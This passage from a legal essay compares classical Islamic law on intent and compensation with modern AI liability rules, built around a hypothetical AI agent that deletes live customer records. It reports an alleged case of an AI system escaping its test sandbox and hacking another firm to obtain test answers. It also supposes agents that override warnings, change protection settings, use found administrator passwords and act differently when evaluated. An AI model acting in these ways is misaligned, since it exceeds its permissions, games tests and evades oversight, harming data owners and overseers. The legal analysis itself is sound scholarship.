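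The argument about fire seems the strongest, because it shows that severing was never the real reason for calling a weapon deadly. But on Wright's account, the council updated the list of deadly weapons and continued to judge by the weapon, so it did not need to establish what Jay Singh had wanted. A court that relies on a fixed sign has to update it whenever a new tool appears, and until it does, the old wording can produce absurd results.

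### Objective standards for AI agents

No jurist has applied the weapon rule to AI agents, but some Western lawyers have reached a similar position from a different starting point. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) observe that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Many areas of law make liability depend on intention, so companies could escape liability by having software do things that would be unlawful if a person did them on purpose. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use the software to objective standards of conduct, since the programs themselves are not the responsible actors.

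Ayres and Balkin give copyright as one example. They would ask whether a company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of copying, rather than whether each output of its model copied a protected work. If the company had made such efforts, its practices would count as fair use, which is a defence to a copyright claim.

This resembles al-Jassas's view more than Damad Efendi's, because Ayres and Balkin use outward conduct so that nobody has to work out what the software intended. But the Hanafis apply their standard to the man who held the weapon, while Ayres and Balkin apply theirs to whoever is responsible for the software.

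Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, do examine the machine, but only to find out about the humans. They describe their framework as a legal fiction that courts can see through. It has three substitutes for the usual elements of fault:

- Goal-directedness stands in for intent. Courts would look for it in the reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training, and in the examples that developers used to fine-tune it.
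- Predictive processing stands in for foresight. The evidence includes warnings and risk scores in the system's own logs.
- Safety architecture stands in for the standard of care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken.

A graph then maps who and what caused the harm, so a court can divide blame among developers, deployers and users. If developers rewarded a system for bypassing copyright protections, Mukherjee and Chang treat that as direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. If developers told the system to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences and it produced harmful content, that suggests recklessness or negligence.

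They argue, less convincingly, that developers who train a model on data reflecting a known risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. But large language models train on so much text that it probably mentions most of the ways software can go wrong. If developers were assumed to know everything in that text, almost every harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer separate careless developers from careful ones. Warnings in the logs are better evidence, although a human has no time to read one that appears two seconds before a deletion.

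In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring functional intentionality, which they define by behaviour, with no claim about consciousness. Evaluators would test a system with planning problems, tasks with several tools, and interruptions, then score it from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan) and coherence. The average score would determine the system's level, from level 0 for an average below 1 to level 4 for 3.6 or more. They give a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight a score of about 3.0, which is level 3, and recommend that a lawyer approve its key clauses.

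Such a score describes what a system generally tends to do. It doesn't settle whether the system intended a particular result, just as knowing that a man can plan ahead doesn't settle whether he planned a particular killing. The average can also hide an agent's inability to foresee what its actions will lead to. An agent that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0, but so does one that scores 4 on purpose, volition and commitment, 3 on coherence and 0 on foresight. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards. They also say that nobody has yet validated the test, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

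Gervais and Nay come closer to the question a judge would face. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. This is a little like fiqh, where intention can count for one purpose and not another.

### Signs in the deleted records

In the case of the deleted customer records, the obvious counterpart to the weapon is the command. Permanently deleting files is like using a sword, while moving them to a recycling folder is like using a stick. Under a strict version of the weapon rule, the use of a permanent deletion command would be enough to establish that the agent deleted the folder deliberately.

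That would misuse the rule, even as an analogy. The weapon separates deadly attacks from less deadly ones, but it does not show whether the attacker knew what he was attacking. The agent would have used the same command whether or not it mistook the live records for test data.

The other schools' signs are more helpful here. A Shafi'i would want to know whether the thrower had seen the waves. If the log shows that the agent opened several files, found orders that customers had placed that morning, and then deleted the folder, that counts heavily against the agent. If the folder held only test data when the agent checked, and an employee moved the live records there a minute later, the case is like one in which the wind rose after the throw. However, the log shows only that the text reached the model, which does not prove that the text influenced what the model did next.

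An agent that gets an error message, changes the folder's protection settings and tries again is comparable to an attacker who strikes repeatedly. Its actions are better evidence of purpose than those of an agent that succeeds the first time. The frail victim might be a database with no backup, provided the agent had information that there was none. The Maliki question about play or fighting resembles the question of whether the agent was working in a test environment. If the company had told it that everything on the machine was a disposable copy, even a deletion that looked reckless could have been innocent.

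Some made-up figures show why the choice of sign matters. Suppose agents wrongly delete live records 1,000 times, knowingly in 100 cases and by mistake in 900. If they use the permanent command in 95% of both groups, it appears in 95 knowing deletions and 855 mistaken ones. Knowing deletions are still 10% of the total, so using the command is no evidence of knowledge. Now suppose that agents overrode a warning about live data in 80 of the knowing cases and 45 of the mistaken ones, where they perhaps took it for a false alarm. In 64% of these 125 cases, the agent knew what it was deleting. Overriding the warning is therefore a useful sign, but someone who treated it as conclusive, as al-Jassas treated the weapon, would be wrong in more than a third of these cases.

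### Tools and permissions

A weapon is evidence of intent largely because the attacker chose it, which was the lawyer's point about the bamboo club. But AI agents often don't choose their tools. A company decides which accounts an agent can use, what it can delete and whether it needs approval first. If permanent deletion was the only way the agent could free space, its use of that command is not evidence of its purpose. The company's decision to allow the command is much better evidence about the company. Chiappetta and Mahari class an agent's freedom to use tools as a design choice. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could ask why a cleaning program had access to live customer records.

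Tools are evidence about the agent when it had a real choice, for example if it could have archived the folder but deleted it instead. An agent also makes a choice when it seeks access nobody gave it, such as by using an administrator's password it found in a file, and it is then more like a man who goes out and buys a sword.

Even then, there may be an innocent explanation. Wright describes a case from the 1870s in which villagers in northern India, one of them carrying a sword, went to capture a wanted man, Lalooa, and killed him. The magistrate inferred from the weapons that they had set out to kill him, but a sword is also a sensible thing to bring when arresting someone who has shot a policeman. Police posters had offered a reward for him dead or alive, and the High Court reduced the sentences to four months. An agent may likewise look for extra access because it can't carry out its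 instructions without it.

A list of dangerous commands would also miss harm that an agent does through somebody else. The Hanafis had this difficulty with poison. Aydın (2018) reports that a poisoner escapes retaliation, and even blood money, if the victim picked up the cup and drank from it himself, although the authorities could still imprison and punish the poisoner. Similarly, an agent could email an employee to say that the customer folder was out of date and ask him to delete it, and the agent's own record would contain the email but no deletion.

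## Third view: make whoever caused the harm pay, whatever was intended

Whether someone owes compensation (*daman*) for damaged property depends mainly on whether they destroyed it by their own act or only did something that led to its destruction.

### Direct doers

The person whose own act destroys the thing is the direct doer (*mubashir*). Under Article 92 of the Majalla, the *Ottoman Civil Code*, he must pay for the loss even if he did not act intentionally. Articles 912 to 914 apply this to both kinds of mistake. A man must pay if he slips and falls on someone else's property and damages it, or if he destroys a thing because he wrongly believes it is his own. A mistake doesn't reduce what he owes for property, although it lightens the penalty for a killing. Even a child who destroys someone's property has to pay for it out of his own.

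Sometimes two people cause the damage together. Under Article 915, a man who grabs someone's clothes must pay half their value if the owner tears them by pulling away. He also owes half if he sits on the edge of a woman's skirt and she tears it by getting up without noticing. She bears the other half of the loss, although she has done nothing wrong.

### Indirect causes

An indirect cause (*mutasabbib*) is a person whose act leads to the destruction in the normal course of events. The Majalla's example is a man who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp, which falls and breaks. He is the direct doer of the damage to the cord and the indirect cause of the damage to the lamp.

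The code has two rules for when someone must pay for harm he caused indirectly, and they are hard to reconcile. Article 93 makes him liable only if he acted intentionally, while Article 924 makes him liable only if his act was wrongful, meaning that he had no justification for it. Suppose a man digs a well in the public highway without permission from the authorities, and someone's animal falls in and dies. Article 924 makes him pay for the animal, but he presumably never wanted to kill it, so under Article 93 he might seem to owe nothing.

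Article 923 counts against reading Article 93 as requiring only that he meant to dig. If a hunter's gunshot frightens an animal and it falls and breaks its leg, the hunter owes nothing, even though he meant to fire. He pays only if he fired to frighten the animal. Article 923 refers back to Article 93, so the intention that matters there seems to be the intention to frighten.

A better way to reconcile the articles is to treat a bad intention as one of the things that can make an act wrongful. A hunter is justified in firing his gun unless he does it to scare somebody's animal. But someone who digs up the highway without permission is in the wrong whatever he intended. The Iraqi Civil Code of 1951, which drew on the Majalla, has a similar rule. *The Law of Civil Responsibility*, a draft teaching paper from Stanford Law School's Iraq Legal Education Initiative, explains that someone who digs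 a well on his own land owes nothing if an animal falls into it, but has to pay if he dug it to kill his neighbour's wandering cow.

Even on the third view, intention sometimes matters. An engineer who is entitled to install an AI agent on a client's computers, but does so hoping that it will wreck the client's records, looks a lot like the landowner who wants to kill the cow. Judging the engineer requires knowing the engineer's intention, but not the agent's.

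### Cages, wells and dangerous animals

Several of the Majalla's cases involve something that moves by itself, which makes them the closest to an AI agent. Under Article 922, a man who opens someone else's birdcage or stable must pay if the bird or animal escapes, even though it left by its own movement.

But under Article 925, if one person's act prepares the way for a loss and another person then voluntarily and directly destroys the thing, only the second person pays. In Article 90's example of the well in the highway, if A digs the well and B causes C's animal to fall into it, only B pays, even though A had no right to dig there.

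Owners generally owe nothing for damage that their animals do of their own accord, but Article 929 makes exceptions. An owner must pay if he knows that his animal is eating someone else's property and does nothing about it. The owner of a bull that gores or a dog that bites must also pay if someone from the district or village has warned him to tie it up and he leaves it loose. Article 928 has a similar rule for a wall that is likely to collapse. The warning must come from someone who lives in the neighbouring house if the wall might fall on it, but anyone can give the warning if the wall might fall on the public highway.

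Some modern scholars of Islamic law compare AI to animals. An Al-Azhar University study, *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, draws on the classical rules about harm caused by animals and legal dependants. It concludes that AI systems are tools without legal capacity, and that manufacturers, programmers and operators can all be liable for actual damage. Applying individual articles of the Majalla to an AI agent, as this section does below, is a modern analogy.

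### Who owes the $100,000?

The company in the deleted customer records example lost its own data, so the example needs others who might owe it money. Suppose the company hires a freelance engineer to free disk space, and she tells an AI agent to clear the test data. The company's hosting provider offers this agent to its customers and has decided what the agent can delete. A separate developer trained the model.

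| What the agent resembles | Engineer (user) | Hosting provider (deploying company) | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | $100,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| A bird in an opened cage | Nothing | $100,000 if it gave the agent access without the company's permission | Nothing |
| A well in the highway | Nothing | Nothing | $100,000 if it had no justification for releasing the model |
| A dangerous animal | Nothing | $100,000 if it ignored a warning | Nothing |
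| A person who acts voluntarily | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If the agent is only a tool, the engineer deleted the records herself, as if she had typed the command. She honestly thought that only test data would be deleted, but the man who destroyed a thing he honestly believed was his own still had to pay. This seems harsh on her, because the agent, unlike a hammer, did something she had not asked for.

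Under the cage analogy, the hosting provider may be liable because it gave the agent a way to reach the live records. If the company had agreed that the agent could access everything on the disk, the provider had a justification and owes nothing. If the engineer had given the agent an administrator's password she had no right to share, she would be in the position of the person who opened the cage.

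The well analogy applies best to the developer, who made something hazardous and left it where the public would come across it. Releasing a model that often confuses live data with test data might be like digging a well in the highway, while running it in the developer's own laboratory is more like digging the well on one's own land. A court would still need some standard for what a developer may release.

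On the animal analogy, the provider is the owner. It pays if it left the agent running after another customer reported that the agent was wiping live folders. A developer that still controlled the model and had received such a warning might also have to pay. Without a warning, the company bears the loss. The awkward result is that the first victim of each new kind of failure gets no compensation, while later victims may recover their full loss.

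### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

Under the cage and well cases, the provider and the developer pay only if no other voluntary act comes between what they did and the loss. But the agent chose to delete the folder, in the sense that it could have picked another action. If that is a voluntary act under Article 925, neither the provider nor the developer is liable. The engineer isn't liable either, because she only gave an order, and Article 89 makes the person who does an act responsible for it, not the person who ordered it, unless the doer was compelled by that order. The company would then have a claim only against the agent, which owns nothing.

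Article 925 refers to a voluntary act by "some other person", which suggests that an AI agent's choice does not count. The cage case supports this reading, since the man who opened the door has to pay even though the bird presumably wants to leave. An agent is arguably more like a person than a bird is, because it can read instructions, compare options and refuse. But Article 925 protects the first person by giving the victim somebody else to claim from. If it were applied to an agent without property, the first person would be protected and the victim would have no one to claim from, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of making good a loss.

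Even if the agent's choice doesn't break the chain of causation, it's possible that nobody has to pay. The bird and the bull both act by themselves, yet the man who opened the cage pays and the bull's owner usually doesn't. The difference seems to be that the first man had no right to open the cage, while the second merely owned a bull. A provider that set up its agent properly and received no warnings is in much the same position as the bull's owner.

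Two other maxims might help the company. Under Article 87, a person who enjoys a thing must also bear its disadvantages, and under Article 88, the burden is proportionate to the benefit. The provider and the developer both earn money from the agent, so perhaps they should also bear its losses. But the code illustrates a closely related maxim with a buyer who uses an animal and then returns it because of a defect. He owes no fee for the use, because he would have borne the loss if the animal had died while he had it. Applying this idea to harm done to other people would stretch it considerably.

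### Product liability in the European Union

Modern product liability law also makes firms pay without proof of fault, but only if the product is defective. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive counts software as a product, and counts a firm that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand as a manufacturer.

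The hosting provider could be liable along with the developer if it sold the agent under its own name, and a victim could then claim the full amount from either. The engineer would not be liable unless she had substantially modified the agent and put it into service. This is almost the reverse of the tool analogy, under which she alone pays.

The victim must show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to show why the agent did what it did. Courts presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

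This is more lenient than the Majalla's rule for direct doers. A man who slips has to pay however careful he was, while a manufacturer pays only for a defect. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Developers of AI models may rely on it often, since they cannot always explain or predict what their models do. But the directive is stricter about third parties. Under Article 925 of the Majalla, a voluntary act by someone else clears the first person, whereas under the directive a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

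None of this would get the company its $100,000 back. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so the company has to rely on its contracts and national law. If the agent had wiped a private customer's family photos, she could claim the cost of recovering them. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

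The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over reviving them. Socialists and Greens wanted AI firms to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation.

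### California's rule on autonomous AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. AB 316 added this rule to the state's civil code as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. The defendant therefore cannot claim that the AI's choice breaks the chain of causation, just as the man who opened the cage cannot blame the bird for flying away.

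But the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the state's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. So the company would probably have to show that the provider was careless, for example in letting a cleaning agent delete live records. The provider could still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that the engineer's instruction was too vague and that she was partly at fault. The provider might also revive the forbidden argument in another form by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. It is unclear how far courts will allow this.

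In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over much greater harm. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the complaint, about 700 agents were involved (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the intrusion was an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

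The attorney general's allegations concern OpenAI's conduct rather than the agents' purpose. They are that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, writes that the complaint criticizes the "rogue" agent story as a way to disclaim responsibility for preventable harm. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

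The Majalla's rules about animals fit this dispute quite well. Under Article 931, an owner owes nothing if his animal breaks loose, enters someone else's land and does damage there of its own accord. But under Article 929, he is liable if he leaves a dangerous animal loose after a warning. On this analogy, a claim by Hugging Face would depend on what OpenAI knew before July, and any earlier escapes would count heavily against OpenAI. The attorney general is instead asking for civil penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, neither of which depends on compensating Hugging Face for its losses.

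### How people judge machines

Ordinary people seem to hold something like the third view about machines, though not about each other. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave participants in the United States dozens of scenarios. Some participants read that a person had done something, and others read that a machine had done the same thing. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the outcomes.

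This helps explain why a law like AB 316 might appeal to the public. But it doesn't show that people are right to judge machines this way, and their judgments may have changed now that so many people use AI.

### Bad luck and dangerous agents

The main objection to the third view is that a bad outcome doesn't show whether an agent is dangerous or was merely unlucky. Suppose one provider's agent checks every folder before deleting it and wrongly deletes live records once in 10,000 jobs. A rival's agent never checks and makes the same mistake once in 100 jobs. If each destroys $100,000 worth of records, both providers owe the same amount, although only the second agent needs urgent attention.

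Over time, though, the careful agent's provider pays an average of $10 per job in compensation, while the careless agent's provider pays $1,000. The second provider therefore has a strong reason to fix or withdraw its agent, and nobody has to find out what either agent intended.

This works best for harms that are frequent and fairly small. If an agent can cause a loss larger than its provider's entire wealth, the first payment may come too late for anyone to learn from it, and the victims may not be fully compensated. Compensation also doesn't cover failed attempts. If an agent tries to wipe the records but a locked folder stops it, its provider pays nothing, however dangerous the agent is.

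*The Law of Civil Responsibility* describes another limit. A woman whose goats keep eating her neighbour's flowers may decide that paying for the flowers is cheaper than building a fence. An AI provider could likewise keep a careless agent running and treat compensation as a business expense. Paying for the harm instead of preventing it may be acceptable for flowers, since the neighbour is compensated, but it would be much worse if the agent were deleting hospital records.

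The same paper gives the best reply to the objection. It argues that compensation may be mainly for the victims, who lose as much from an accident as from a deliberate act, and that criminal law is better suited to punishing culpable conduct. This seems right but incomplete. The provider also has to decide whether the agent is safe to keep using, and that depends partly on whether the agent made an honest mistake or knew that the records were live.

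## Fourth view: only a legally accountable person can intend

On the fourth view, an AI agent can't know or intend things in a way that matters to the law, because the law addresses its commands and prohibitions only to accountable people. Asking whether an agent made an honest mistake or knew what it was deleting assumes that it can. Most Muslim scholars who write about AI take roughly this position. But under classical jurists' rules for children, the insane and slaves, a person often has accountability, intention or liability without having all three.

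### Accountability and legal capacity

In a saying from Amrayn's *Sunan Abu Dawood, Book of Prescribed Punishments*, the Prophet names three kinds of people whose actions are not recorded: a sleeper until he wakes, an insane person until he regains his reason, and a boy until he reaches puberty. To be accountable (*mukallaf*), a person therefore needs reason and maturity. He also needs free choice, since someone who acts under compulsion carries out another person's decision. In that case, the Majalla holds the person who gave the order responsible.

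Legal capacity (*ahliyya*) is a separate matter and has two kinds. The capacity to have rights and duties (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) depends only on being a living human. Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, explain that even an unborn child has part of this capacity, since it can inherit property but cannot yet owe anything. The capacity is complete after birth, so a baby can own a house and owe money, though a guardian must handle the payments. The capacity to act with legal effect (*ahliyyat al-ada'*) depends on mental maturity, so the baby cannot sell the house.

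A person's debts belong to his *dhimma*, which works like a legal account in his name. A baby has a *dhimma* years before it is accountable for anything.

### Children and the insane

Malik, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, held that a child who kills someone does not face retaliation, and that the killing counts as a mistake even if the child meant it. *Hadith 1499B1*, a passage from his legal collection, the *Muwatta*, also covers a child and an adult who kill a man by mistake. Each killer's *'aqila*, a group made up mainly of male relatives, then pays half the blood money on the killer's behalf. The Hanafis likewise class a child's deliberate killing as a mistake and make the *'aqila* pay.

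"Mistake" cannot have its ordinary meaning here, because a ten-year-old who waits behind a door with a knife hasn't struck by accident or taken his victim for a deer. This is even clearer in a Shi'i report in Thaqalayn's *Chapter on One Whose Intentional Act is Considered a Mistake*. Someone asks the imam Muhammad al-Baqir about a blind man who deliberately gouged out a sighted person's eye. The imam replies that a blind man's deliberate act is like a mistake, so he owes blood money from his own wealth. If he has none, the imam owes it, so that the victim does not lose his right. The blind man was presumably a sane adult, and nobody doubted what he had wanted to do.

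In both cases the jurists accept that the act was deliberate and then give it the consequences of a mistake. This suggests the fourth view is better understood as a claim about legal effects than about minds. A child can intend to kill, but his intention doesn't expose him to the penalty an adult would face.

The jurists still attached consequences to what such people had done. According to *Blood-Money*, another chapter of the *Muwatta*, when an adult and a child murder a man together, the adult faces execution and the child owes half the blood money. The same chapter reports that an official wrote to the caliph Muawiya about a madman who had killed someone. Muawiya told him to tie the madman up but not to retaliate.

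Under Article 916 of the Majalla, a child who damages someone's property must pay for it himself. If he has no property of his own, the victim must wait until he can pay and cannot claim from his guardian. A seven-year-old who smashes a neighbour's lamp therefore pays now if he has inherited money, but otherwise may not pay until ten years later.

### Slaves

An adult slave's position was almost the opposite of a child's. He was sane and mature, so he could sin, and a court could treat a killing he committed as deliberate. In *Blood-Money*, Malik rules that if a free man and a slave together murder another slave, the slave faces execution and the free man pays half the victim's value. But a slave owned nothing in his own right, so he could not pay for damage.

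Malik's solution, in *Wills and Testaments*, also part of the *Muwatta*, is to attach the claim to the slave's person and limit it to his price. The owner may either pay for what the slave took or ruined and keep him, or hand him over to the victim. If a slave worth 500 dirhams ruined goods worth 800, the owner would lose at most 500 and the victim would bear the other 300.

The owner had to answer for this even though he had done nothing wrong and had perhaps forbidden the act. So fiqh already had rules for someone who could plan and intend but worked for another person and had no money. Those rules also treated human beings as property, which is a good reason to be careful about borrowing from them.

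### What Muslim scholars say about AI

Scholars broadly agree that AI is not accountable. Ashaari and colleagues reviewed 33 papers from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's session in Doha, eight of which deal mainly with legal capacity. All eight deny that AI is a mukallaf, because it lacks full reason, free will and moral awareness. On this majority view, AI has no dhimma and neither kind of capacity, so it cannot validly make a contract or perform an act of worship.

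*The Shariah Guidelines for Programmers and Users in the Artificial Intelligence System* (Albada, 2025), published by the University of Kufa in Iraq, reaches the same conclusion. It attributes an AI's acts to the people who made or directed it and does not let them escape responsibility by pointing to the machine's independence. However, the study assumes that AI remains a tool in human hands however complex it becomes, so it offers little to anyone who doubts this.

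The Islamic finance paper *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* describes all present AI as narrow, meaning that it performs specific tasks such as recognising faces or trading at high speed. That description fits a trading program well but is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent that can both write software and negotiate with a supplier. Ashaari and colleagues complain that many of the Doha papers don't distinguish narrow from general AI. They add that even a general AI, despite its greater ability, would have no soul and would still not be accountable.

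A minority of scholars are more open to giving AI some legal capacity. Ashaari and colleagues report that the Malaysian scholar Mohamad Akram Laldin set out three options: AI has no capacity, it has a limited capacity for rights and duties, or it might come to have a capacity to act in some contexts. An AI's role in managing property or carrying out automated contracts might then be recognised, but not any role that requires intention and moral awareness. The humans involved would still bear responsibility, in layers. Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi, from India, cautiously proposed making AI a legal entity while still assigning liability to manufacturers, owners or users. The Al-Azhar study *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also finds no juristic obstacle to giving AI a limited legal capacity or a financial personality in future, if technological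 change makes that necessary.

The Academy itself decided much less than these papers argue. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the development and use of AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

- Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
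- It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten individuals, society or national security.
- People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The resolution also recommends specialised symposiums and a study of whether Islamic law allows AI to have legal personality. It contains no ruling on capacity, intention or liability. The council left legal personality for further study even though the Academy's scholars had already heard eight papers that denied AI legal capacity. It would therefore be wrong to cite the resolution as a ruling that AI can never be a legal person.

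### AI as a slave authorised to trade

In their work on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, Saparwadi and colleagues compare autonomous AI to a slave whose master has authorised him to trade. The slave's purchases and sales were valid, and they say the master was responsible for all the resulting debts. They propose treating an autonomous AI in the same way, as an agent whose code limits its authority.

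One obstacle is that classical law requires an agent to have reason. Saparwadi and colleagues answer that this requirement is meant to ensure that the agent carries out its task properly, and that a capable AI can do so. They also suggest that an AI has a "functional" form of discernment if it can check the conditions of a contract and reject bad inputs. This test seems too easy to pass, because a vending machine that returns a foreign coin does much the same thing. They concede that functional discernment falls short of reason, and that their analogy between an AI and a slave is of the weaker kind because a slave has an intellect and an AI does not.

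The intention behind a contract that an AI negotiates is also hard to find. The Hanafis treat offer and acceptance as the only essential element of a contract, while most jurists also count the parties. Saparwadi and colleagues think the Hanafi approach suits smart contracts better, since the code can express an agreement that humans have already made. This works if two companies agree in advance that insurance will pay out whenever a flight is more than two hours late. It works less well if a company tells an agent to find a good supplier and the agent agrees to terms that nobody at the company has considered. The company has consented to the agent making a deal, but perhaps not on these terms.

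The proposal is weakest on liability for damage. Saparwadi and colleagues generally make the owner or user pay, but say a principal may owe nothing if the AI behaves unforeseeably and violates its coded limits. Suppose the hosting provider programmed its agent to delete only test data, and the agent deleted the live customer records. The provider could argue that the agent had exceeded its mandate. If that argument succeeded, the company that owned the records would bear the $100,000 loss, because the agent has no money. Malik did not allow owners this excuse. When a slave stole, the master had to pay or give him up, even though he had not authorised the theft.

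Malik's limit on liability would work badly for AI, though. An owner who handed over a slave lost something valuable, which the victim received. With an AI agent, the victim might receive only a program that anyone can use for a small monthly fee, while the developer keeps the original. If the agent's price also capped the claim, the victim would recover almost nothing. Guarantees and *takaful*, a form of mutual insurance, would protect victims better, and Saparwadi and colleagues suggest them for cases involving several parties.

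### Can an unaccountable agent be a doer?

In their June 2026 paper for the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, AbuTaleb and colleagues go further than denying that AI can be liable. They argue that AI is only a tool because it has no sentience, will or moral agency. They conclude that it can be neither a direct doer nor an indirect cause, because both categories apply only to accountable humans. Some of the Doha papers disagree. According to Ashaari and colleagues' summary, these papers treat AI as a "technical" cause of the harm and the human as the direct doer.

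Article 916 of the Majalla is a problem for this argument. A child is not accountable, but the Majalla puts its rule about children in the section on direct destruction, next to the rule about a man who slips and falls on someone's goods. A child who destroys goods does so by his own act and owes their value. Similarly, a sleeper's actions do not go on record, yet if he rolls over and suffocates someone, the Hanafis count this as a killing and require blood money. If children and sleepers can be direct doers, an AI's lack of accountability does not by itself show that it can't be one. This objection is a modern inference from the code, and it doesn't show that any classical jurist would have accepted a machine as a doer.

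The best reply is that children and sleepers are human beings, and so have a dhimma, the legal capacity to hold rights and obligations. A child can own property and owe debts, so a court can order him to pay, even if the victim must wait for the money. An AI agent has no dhimma and would not gain one by maturing.

This is a good reason not to hold an AI liable, but it leaves open whether an AI can count as having directly destroyed the records. The law of slavery treated these as separate questions, so a slave could be the one who ruined the goods while his owner was liable for the loss. AbuTaleb and colleagues may want to avoid calling an AI a doer because a voluntary act by someone else can clear the people who set events in motion of liability. But a jurist could prevent that more directly by ruling that an AI agent's act never clears the humans behind it.

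AbuTaleb and colleagues also reject comparing an AI to a small child who accidentally breaks something in a shop. They argue that developers can constrain an AI through guardrails, confidence thresholds, extra checks and human approval, so harm usually comes from a decision to release an immature system. This is right about many cases but less convincing about the most capable agents, given California's allegation that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its own agents. Releasing an agent that nobody can reliably constrain may itself be negligent, but that concerns the developer's fault and doesn't settle what the agent is. A better reason to reject the comparison is that Article 916 protects the guardian, so developers in the guardian's place would owe nothing.

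The paper is more cautious elsewhere. It asks jurists to examine whether AI is a mere tool or needs new legal treatment, and lists autonomy, unpredictability, learning and results that no programmer intended as relevant features. AI agents have several of these features, so jurists might not conclude that they are mere tools.

AbuTaleb and colleagues make a stronger argument about religious rulings. A scholar who issues a ruling forms an intention, can explain his reasoning and is personally liable before God and the community. Nobody behind a model's output can answer for the reasoning in this way. They point out that this difference doesn't depend on any theory of what thought is made of. On this version of the fourth view, an AI might have something like an intention but still lack the standing to answer for it.

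### Legal personality

The reply about children relies on the fact that they can own property. But fiqh already recognises some owners that aren't human. Saparwadi and colleagues mention the public treasury and the *waqf*, a charitable endowment, which have their own assets and responsibilities. Modern jurists have used them as precedents for recognising companies. An endowment has no reason or free will, so owning property can't require either.

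Ashaari and colleagues reply that a company has human representatives and a structure of responsibility, while an AI does not. That is true today, but lawmakers could require each AI agent to have a human representative and a bank account. The Al-Azhar study's "financial personality" seems to be such an idea. This status would give the agent a dhimma of sorts without making it accountable, much as the law does for an endowment.

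Saparwadi and colleagues oppose making AI a legal subject. They argue that AI would then have rights to vote, worship and go to school that it could not exercise. This argument is weak, because companies are legal persons and do none of these things. Their much more serious worry, for which they cite the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, is that people could use the new legal person to protect themselves from liability. For example, if a provider set up an agent as a separate legal person with $5,000 in its account and the agent destroyed $100,000 worth of records, the victim might recover only $5,000.

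Western lawyers have had a similar debate. Saparwadi and colleagues discuss Emre Bayamlioglu, who proposed giving autonomous software a status like a company's because it can be hard to work out who is responsible for a loss. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for the damage they cause. The European Union's later directive on product liability makes manufacturers pay instead. Farajpour, Mahmoudi Moghadam and colleagues compare Iranian and European Union law in *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence*. They find full legal personality unnecessary at present and open to theoretical and practical objections, but think a limited form could be workable if the law also made clear what producers, operators and supervisors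 are liable for.

Legal personality would help victims only if somebody put enough money into the agent's account. But if lawmakers can force a provider to fund an agent, they can also force the provider to buy insurance, and the victim gets the same payment without a new kind of legal person. Legal personality would be more useful if nobody could identify the agent's owner, but then it is unclear who would have funded the account.

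### Punishing an AI agent

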